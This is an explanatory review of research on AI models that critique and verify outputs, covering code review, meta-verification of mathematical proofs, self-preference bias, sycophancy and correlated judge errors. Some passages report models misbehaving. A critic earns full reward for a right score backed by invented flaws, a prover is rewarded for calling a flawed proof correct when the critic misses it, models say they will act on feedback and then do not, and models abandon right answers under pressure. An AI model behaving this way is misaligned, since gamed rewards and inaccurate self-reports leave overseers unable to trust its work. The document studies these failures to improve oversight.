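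OpenAI uses different settings for reviewing real code and for the automated checks that provide rewards while its models learn to write code. The training checks are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for them to be over-sensitive. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended. A single critic with a single threshold would probably do one of these jobs badly.

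The deployed reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments in OpenAI's internal engineering work. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and more than 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive.

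These figures suggest that the reviewer is right far more often than a critic with a 30% false-alarm rate would be. They are only indirect evidence, because a code author may accept a mistaken comment to save time or ignore a correct one about something minor. They also don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. To test for missed bugs, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and more computation mostly reduced false alarms. But the test could not include bugs that the earlier reviewer had overlooked. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

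### DeepSeekMath-V2 and meta-verification

A software engineer can often settle an objection by running the code. A mathematical proof written in ordinary language offers no such test, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that learned both to write proofs and to criticise them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started by having mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a critic, which they call the verifier, to write an analysis of each proof and end with a score. Provided the response had the right format, the reward was:

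score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

This reward does not depend on whether the analysis is true. If a proof deserves 0, the critic earns the full reward for giving it 0, even if every flaw in its analysis is invented. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example of a correct verdict with a useless explanation. The question was how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 make the product (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The answer is 48, and a model had answered 54. A critic without special training rejected 54, then calculated the count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the answer was correct after all. A reward based only on the verdict would treat this critique as perfect.

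Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians scored a sample of the critic's analyses according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these quality scores, and its output became another factor in the critic's reward:

reward = format × score reward × quality of the analysis

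An analysis in which every reported flaw is invented gets a quality of 0, and one that mixes real and invented flaws gets 0.5. Because the reward's terms are multiplied, a critic that gives the right score for entirely invented reasons now gets no reward. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained just as accurate.

The meta-verifier assigned both of those quality scores. Since the critic had been trained to score well with the meta-verifier, some of the rise could come from learning what it accepts. The meta-verifier is also instructed to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It catches false alarms but not misses, so a quality score of 0.96 does not measure how many flaws the critic overlooks. During training, the score reward penalises misses, because an expert has already scored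 the proof.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) later applied the same kind of reward to a model that critiques images. It compared having the second model check written explanations with having it check boxes drawn around the alleged flaws.

#### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues next used the critic to train a model that writes proofs. They noticed that when this model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. So they made its reward depend partly on the assessment:

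reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

Here the critic supplies the proof score, and the self-score's accuracy is one minus the distance between the two scores. The table assumes that the response has the right format and that, except in the second row, every flaw the model reports is real.

| Critic's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
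|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, citing an invented flaw | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward if it admits this, but a correct proof always gets much more than a well-described failure, so the best strategy is to find and repair flaws before answering. However, a self-assessment counts as honest when it agrees with the critic. If the critic misses a real, fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, the model gets a reward of 1.00 for declaring the proof correct and only 0.76 for reporting the flaw as fatal. A later section covers what happens when training repeatedly rewards such misses.

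#### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the critic needed new training examples that were also harder for people to score. Shao and colleagues automated this in three steps:

1. The critic analyses each proof several times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes several meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
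3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof receives that score. If no analysis reports a legitimate flaw, it receives a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is thrown away.

A hypothetical example illustrates why both kinds of repetition are necessary. Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw. Sixteen independent analyses then have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, 56% of sound proofs will receive at least one false alarm. Suppose a single meta-verification check confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time. A majority of five independent checks does so only about 6% of the time. If one confirmed analysis is enough to settle the score, these checks reduce the share of sound proofs wrongly marked as flawed from 56% to about 5%.

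The calculation assumes that the checks make errors independently. If all five checks accept the same invented flaws, about 15% of sound proofs will have a confirmed false alarm. If the critic can't detect a certain kind of error, no number of analyses will find it, and the faulty proof will enter the training data with a perfect score. Shao and colleagues used this procedure instead of human scoring in their last two rounds of training and report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

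### Does the checker need a checker?

A meta-verifier also makes mistakes, so it seems to need its own checker, and so on without end. Popper faced the same problem with scientific tests, since any observation report can also be tested. He answered that scientists stop at statements that are easy to test and that they can agree on, and can reopen the question whenever someone doubts one. For this to work with models, each check must be easier than the one before, and the last must be supported by something other than the model's own judgement.

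There is good evidence that checking a specific criticism can be easier than judging a whole solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on both tasks, using the same research-level mathematics. For each specific criticism, the model had to judge whether the proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for specific errors, where 0.5 is guessing. The same model did both tasks, but in the second it did not have to search for the error.

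Nie and colleagues built a system on this difference. One component splits a solution into smaller and smaller pieces and lists everything that might be wrong. Another classifies each suspected error as not real, minor or substantial, and the system rejects the solution if it confirms even one substantial error. With thresholds that rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, the system rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, compared with 38.4% for a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution. Training the second component raised the system's rate to 89.6%. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test solutions, so results on new problems would probably be somewhat worse.

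The gain matters most when valid solutions are rare. If 5% of candidate solutions are valid and the false-alarm rate is 5%, an expert who reads everything the vote accepts will read about 13 solutions for each valid one. The new system reduces that to about seven, and the trained version to about three. But the second component judges only the errors proposed to it, so it will not help with a flaw that neither the first component nor anyone else has raised.

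*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), however, reports little or no benefit from having a model criticise its own criticism. The researchers had a model check each step of a solution without knowing the answer. They compared a single check, votes over 16 checks, and a procedure in which the model criticised and then revised its own check. They trained new critics on the resulting labels and scored them by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on right and wrong solutions. Critics trained on votes over the final verdicts scored 66.6 without written explanations and 65.0 with them. Adding a round of self-criticism after the vote changed these scores to 66.9 and 63.7. Voting separately on each step worked best. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

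The last check can also rely on expert annotations rather than a model's opinion. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts have already marked the errors in each proof. The meta-verifier is instructed not to grade the proof again, only to decide whether the flaws a critic reports match the experts' list, including the first fatal error. This reveals missed errors as well as false alarms, but only for proofs that experts have annotated.

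DeepSeek's chain began with expert scores, and mathematicians also marked the finished model's proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition. They judged that it had fully solved 11 of the 12 problems, for 118 points out of 120, when the best human score was 90. The model had generated and revised many proofs, and its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of its own checks. This is strong evidence that two rounds of automatic labelling had not ruined the critic, but it doesn't show how often the critic passes a faulty proof when it checks only once.

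### Do models go easier on their own text?

Self-critique has another problem if a model judges its own text more leniently than the same text from someone else. McAleese and colleagues found similar leniency in human contractors, who typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

Many experiments have found models ranking their own answers highly, but this is hard to interpret because a high ranking can be deserved. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers and found that every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. One GPT model, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones, but its answers were the second best in the panel, so it deserved many of those wins. It also gave its own answers fewer points than the other judges did, so comparing points alone would suggest that it underrates itself. The clearest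 evidence of bias comes from two Qwen models, which had the weakest answers but still ranked them higher than outside judges did.

A model judging answers to a problem it cannot solve may prefer a wrong answer to a right one, regardless of which model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the difference as self-preference.

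*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only where the text appeared. Models wrote patches for real software faults and then rated their correctness, and software tests showed which patches worked. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The model mostly raised its ratings of patches that failed, so the bias would make the model miss more faulty patches.

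Neither telling a model "you wrote this" nor giving it more room to reason made much difference. The effect largely disappeared when the patch in the model's turn came from a different model, so it seems to depend on the model continuing from text it produced, rather than on whether the text is presented as its own. Developers can easily remedy this by copying the draft into a new conversation and asking for the critique there.

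*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a larger effect. Models corrected errors in their own output less often than they corrected the same errors when a user presented them. The shortfall averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained for extended reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models corrected more of their own errors when made to continue their answers with a word such as "But" or "However", so they had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to separate writing from reviewing, though it did not measure the shortfall itself.

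*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no such bias. The experiment used drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capitals. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking another. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a different model did the same in a new one. Across 85 drafts, the models that had written them rejected 15.3% of these edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the reasons the writing models gave for rejecting an edit concerned a fault in it, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme.

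The sample was too small to rule out differences below about 13 percentage points, and all four models were mid-tier. The outsiders also came from other model families, some of which were much stricter than others. Still, the result need not conflict with the other two. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge a whole patch, while Guey and Bougault showed them a specific change to a short text. A model may overlook an error in its own draft but recognise it when someone else points it out, which would fit the finding that judging a named error is easier than finding one.

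### Better authors, harder errors

A model can also seem biased towards its own work because its errors are hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark each of 1,860 steps in olympiad-level proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When these models acted as critics, Gemini missed more errors in its own proofs than in the others', but GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's proofs, which suggests that Gemini's errors are harder to catch. All three critics caught errors most easily in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author. OpenAI's usage figures are ambiguous in the same way. Its code reviewer and Codex agent share an underlying model, and authors acted on a smaller share of the reviewer's comments about Codex's code than about people's code. This could reflect bias, or Codex could make subtler mistakes.

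In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the critics were likewise worse at catching stronger models' errors. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

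The strong author's lower base rate of errors makes this worse. Suppose the weak author is right half the time, the strong author is right 90% of the time, and the critic rejects 5% of right answers from either. Out of 1,000 answers from the weak author, the critic rejects 340 of the 500 wrong ones and 25 of the 500 right ones, so 93% of its objections are justified. Out of 1,000 from the strong author, it rejects 17 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones, so only 27% of its objections are justified. The same critic's J falls from 0.63 to 0.12.

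False alarms depend more on how hard the question is. Zhou and colleagues found that critics often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. On the hardest questions, 39.1% of false alarms involved such a mistake. GPT-4o, the stronger critic, had little advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B when both judged answers from strong models, because both missed most of the errors.

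Pandit and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the 29 critics they tested. GPT-4.1's overall scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only 14% of faulty ones. GPT-5 did far better, with a J of 0.73 for individual steps. Pandit and colleagues are also encouraged that, on most problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a critic that accepted every step would match the share written correctly, so exceeding that share shows only that the model rejected more faulty steps than correct ones.

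CriticGPT's critiques didn't significantly help people choose between two solutions to a difficult competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to each problem to get one that passed, and they suspected that they had spent much more computation on finding the solutions than on criticising them.

More recent results suggest that a longer search can make up for some of this. Nie and colleagues ran their system, using leading commercial models, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. In all 11, the system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. The system also found a mistake in another paper, which proved a number theory conjecture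 that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed that mistake.

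## How do models respond to right and wrong criticism?

A model can respond wrongly to a critique in two ways. It can keep a wrong answer despite a correct critique, or replace a right answer with a wrong one because of a mistaken critique. The final answer is wrong in both cases, so it doesn't show which error occurred. But the obvious remedies are opposites, since a model that makes the first error should change its answers more readily and one that makes the second should change them less readily.

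### Ignoring correct criticism

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models use criticism that is close to ideal. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini critiqued the answer. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer and, for some tests, a worked solution, but a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the critique. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all its earlier attempts and their critiques. Models revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

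All five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, typically improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using every sound critique. On GPQA, a test of advanced science, they finished 3 to 8 points below.

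The critiques helped. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with them, 26.7 points higher than when the feedback said only that its answer was wrong. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to the one or two options they had chosen first, although even that minimal feedback should have been enough. A model that ruled out each rejected option would get every four-option question right by its fourth attempt.

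OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that the two versions of Claude never corrected, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Depending on the test, o4-mini attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use a clear and accurate critique, and most of the rest to faulty critiques. The first category includes cases where Claude couldn't follow the critique as well as cases where it disregarded it. Every uncorrected error on AIME was in this category, and some of those problems may have been too hard for Claude.

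The models' statements did little to predict their behavior. When the researchers asked the models whether they understood the feedback and would update their view, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time, but then often did not update it.

To see whether confidence explains the resistance, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped them by final answer, and calculated the entropy:

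entropy = −Σ (probability of each answer × log of that probability)

The entropy of a model's answers is 0 if it always gives the same answer and 0.69 if it is evenly split between two. Ten rounds of feedback produced almost no improvement when entropy was low, and 40% to 80% of the possible improvement when it was higher. An early version of the paper ruled out overconfidence as a cause, but the published version concludes that high confidence predicts resistance to feedback.

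The link between low entropy and resistance is real but partly built into the measurement, because the researchers sampled the 50 answers after showing the model the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after seeing a correct critique is already resisting it, so low entropy is partly a measure of the resistance it is meant to explain. When the researchers forced variety by sampling 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried, accuracy rose further but stayed below the ceiling.

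### Exact feedback from a program

Some of GPT-4.1 mini's critiques were wrong even though it could see the answers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by having a program write the feedback. Each task was to write a text that met rules a program can check, such as having an exact number of words and keeping certain phrases. After each draft the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or cut. The researchers gave 19 models up to eight revisions on each of 480 cases in each of three families of rules. Here are seven of the models:

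| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Combined sentence rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
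| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The strongest systems nearly solve these tasks, so not all language models have trouble acting on exact feedback. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, matched GLM-5.2 and easily beat Qwen3 32B.

Llama might have done well only because it wrote better first drafts. To test this, the researchers gave Llama and another small model the same drafts on 240 exact-length cases. When both started from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 9B in 8.3%. Llama led by more than 40 percentage points in all six comparisons, and it did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

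The researchers also kept a text fixed and varied only the number of words to add or cut. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every request between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too many words or add too few, so its failures look more like inaccurate edits than a failure to act on the request.

Depending on the family of rules, 79% to 90% of failed attempts repeated an earlier draft exactly, and about half or more ended with the same text three times in a row. Among attempts still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repeats were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the draft was from its target.

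One possible cause of the repetition is that the model copies from earlier drafts in the conversation. The researchers took exact-length cases in which a model had begun repeating itself and deleted the earlier dialogue, keeping only the task, the current draft and the latest report. The share of cases in which the next revision broke the repetition rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. For some other models and tasks, deleting the dialogue made the next revision less likely to break the repetition. Clearing the history is easy enough to be worth trying, but it doesn't give a model the skill to make the correction.

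*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) indicates how much correct criticism adds to revision alone. On responses with deliberately introduced faults, feedback raised a large model's rate of fixing the problem from 86.3% to 95.6%, and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. On more natural examples, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. The weaker model gained more from feedback but still made less complete use of it.

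Refusing a valid correction can also be reasonable. In a pilot for their experiment on accepting edits, Guey and Bougault showed models several nearly identical fixes at once. The models accepted only about 44% of them, and in roughly half of the refusals they pointed out that another fix already dealt with the problem. When the researchers showed one fix per draft, acceptance rose to 84%.

### Giving in to mistaken criticism

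Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt a user's view. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether it depends on how a disagreement is presented to the model. They used multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently, chosen so that the model under test had been right about half the time. They showed this model the other model's answer either as a user's objection in the next turn or side by side with its original answer for it to judge.

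The eight models adopted the competing answer more often when a user raised it as an objection. Objections with detailed reasoning were more persuasive, even when their conclusion was wrong. A casual remark such as "The answer should be C" also swayed models more than a formal request to assess the same answer. A system that revises its own drafts could therefore benefit from showing the draft and its proposed replacement side by side, instead of presenting the critique as a user's complaint.

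In self-critique, the model may write the mistaken argument itself. *Who Flips?* (2026) distinguishes a model's willingness to argue for a wrong answer from its ability to resist that argument later. A model that readily invents objections may do little harm to its drafts if it also recognizes that those objections are wrong.

### Right answers abandoned, wrong answers corrected

Counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure reveals little unless the count separates initially right answers from initially wrong ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the terms regressive sycophancy for changes from right to wrong and progressive sycophancy for changes from wrong to right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both in small open models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC, which covers science. After each answer,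 the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and gave no reason. The model could then write a reply before choosing again, with the reply's length limited to a set number of tokens (words or word fragments).

| Model and test | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
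| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

The break-even rule for revision also applies here, because the share of right answers a model abandons is one minus its keep rate, and the share of wrong answers it corrects is its repair rate. OLMo-2 started at 76.6% on ARC, just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%. This is consistent with its small drop in accuracy, though the drop could also be due to chance.

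When the Qwen models had room for a longer reply, they corrected far more wrong answers and abandoned right ones at a similar or slightly higher rate. Much of the gain in corrections may have come from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge, because the models had given their first answers without any reasoning. Lee did not compare this with letting them reason without a challenge.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result in conversational question answering. Models dropped correct answers when challenged without an argument, but they didn't correct wrong answers when challenged or asked again. The difference may come from the kind of question, since longer reasoning can fix a calculation but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

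### Current models under pressure

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with reasoning switched off. A user proposed the same wrong answer three times in a row. On well-established facts, the models ended up agreeing in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they agreed 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to refute the user, and 48.0% of the time when they had to combine 12 or 16 clues.

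The researchers then used each model's first answers in other conversations to separate the puzzles it could reliably solve from those it could not. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they could not. Most concessions therefore came from models with no reliable answer of their own. Adopting a confident user's answer is still a mistake here, but it is more understandable when the model can't reliably solve the puzzle than when it can.

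Maximum reasoning eliminated these concessions in the two models the researchers tested with it. Agreement on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose first answers rose from 24.4% to 98.1% correct. Claude Sonnet 5's drop is partly due to missing data, because it ran out of tokens on some of the largest puzzles. In the conversations it completed in both settings, agreement fell by 7.8 points.

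How the user applied pressure mattered little. Across all tasks, including questions of opinion, simply repeating the proposed answer succeeded 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than adding fallacies or emotional appeals. But the user was wrong on every question with a known answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models that never gave in would have accepted a correct objection.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how models respond to both right and wrong criticism. They replayed conversations with and without the user's objection to measure how often a model would have changed its answer anyway. In one task, the model had to follow a short program that repeatedly updates two counters, then say whether the result was above or below a threshold.

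Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to objections by redoing the calculation. It showed numerical working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% of replies to most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it switched sides in 98% of its replies without visible working.

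One measure of how well a model discriminates is the rate at which it gives up wrong answers minus the rate at which it gives up right ones, which has the same form as Youden's J. Under the same objection, Sonnet 4.6 scored +51 points and Haiku 4.5 scored −16.5, so Haiku gave up right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A single count of changed answers would not show whether the answers given up were right or wrong.

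Written reasoning can make a model less likely to abandon an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a complete, correct derivation. Objections raised the rate at which the model dropped the right answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 when the earlier answer gave just the value and verdict. A derivation with one corrupted step also made the model less likely to drop the resulting wrong answer when the user expressed doubt without stating a view. The model still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies to two such objections, while abandoning the correct one in only 6% and 4%. A repeat with new problems was inconclusive about whether a derivation protects correct answers.

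### What happens inside the model

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for the internal process by which a model notices an error. They used four open models that write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into this reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the written reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but the model still gave the correct final answer, $18.

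On grade-school problems, the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct final answer without correcting faulty reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and they openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected it openly. The effect persisted on newly written problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the original question, so ignoring the reasoning and starting again can't be the whole explanation.

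Phan and colleagues then compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, between runs where the model recovered from an inserted error and runs where its reasoning was correct throughout. A simple linear classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The researchers subtracted the average activations of the correct runs from those of the recovery runs and called the result a critique vector. When they translated this vector into the words it made more likely, those words included "Wait", "Nope" and "However".

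A classifier can pick up on differences that have no effect on the answer, so changing the activations was the stronger test. Adding the vector while the model worked raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the grade-school problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. Adding it also made all four models about 5 points better at finding human-labeled errors in model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. This is good evidence that the vector affects error correction, although it may also make models more doubtful in general.

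Adding the vector sometimes made a model treat correct solutions as wrong, most clearly in Qwen3-4B. On problems without inserted errors, the gains were small and a few scores fell slightly.

The models seem to recover less well from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. On the original grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 8B reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning 17.5% of the time and gave a correct final answer in only about one in nine of those cases. The model would probably not have made the inserted mistake itself, so it may notice that mistake much more easily than one that comes from its own misunderstanding.

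### Can one level of stubbornness work?

The simplest way to make a model less sycophantic is to make it more reluctant to change its answers. Lee did this in Qwen3-4B by adding a vector that separates right answers the model kept from right answers it abandoned. In a test where the model had to answer without reasoning, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not change.

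An example shows the limits of any such setting. Suppose a critic flags 70% of wrong drafts and 30% of right ones. When the model revises a draft in response to a flag, it corrects a wrong draft half the time and always makes a right one wrong. The table gives the model's accuracy after revision under four policies.

| How the model treats flags | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
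| Ignores all of them | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Follows half, at random | 51.3% | 71.5% |
| Follows all of them | 52.5% | 63.0% |
| Follows 90% of correct flags and 10% of mistaken ones | 64.3% | 83.9% |

If the model treats all flags alike, its accuracy changes in proportion to the share it follows. It therefore does best by following either all of them or none, depending on how good the drafts and the critic are. In this example, a model that starts at 50% accuracy should follow every flag, and one that starts at 80% should ignore them all. Only a model that distinguishes correct flags from mistaken ones improves substantially in both cases.

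Lee's results suggest that reasoning helps a model tell right criticism from wrong criticism. Lee trained a classifier only on wrong answers, to predict which ones the model would correct. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. This is consistent with the model having a single tendency to change answers, whether they are right or wrong. When the model had room to reason, the classifier no longer improved on predictions based on the model's confidence.

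Asking a model for better judgement may not be enough. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect when its replies were short. Lee also tried applying the "keep" vector only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, this would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. With the actual classifiers, the best of which ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, the gain was at most 0.4 points. Sonnet 4.6 was much better at telling right criticism from wrong in the counter task because it redid the calculation, but that only works when the model can check the claim.

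## What can be done when critiques contradict each other?

Redoing a calculation settles a factual disagreement, such as the one over which step of the opening sum was wrong, but not a disagreement about what makes a solution good. For example, one critic might object that the solution skips steps, and another that it is too long for a reader who only wants the total. Both may have described the solution accurately.

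Combining critics' verdicts can bring the result closer to the truth when they disagree because some of them made mistakes, but when they apply different standards, it hides a choice that somebody ought to make deliberately. Asking each critic to name the flaw and the requirement it breaks often shows which has happened. If the critics agree on the requirement, their dispute is factual, and evidence could settle it. A disagreement that recurs when the critics judge again is harder to interpret, since it can come from a systematic error, a different standard or both.

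### Voting and shared errors

The simplest remedy for error is a majority vote. If three independent critics are each right 70% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With nine such critics, the vote is right about 90% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more are added. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result about juries in 1785. It assumes that the critics' errors are independent.

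The finding that nine leading models provide about two votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and measured how often each pair of models erred on the same items. The average correlation was 0.391, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the models always err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

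effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Nine models provide 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, effective votes, and the first five already provide nearly 2. Adding more models can't raise the total above one divided by the correlation, which is about 2.6 here.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where models with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and asking for written reasoning raised the correlation between models to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies.

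Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test in which the critic picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

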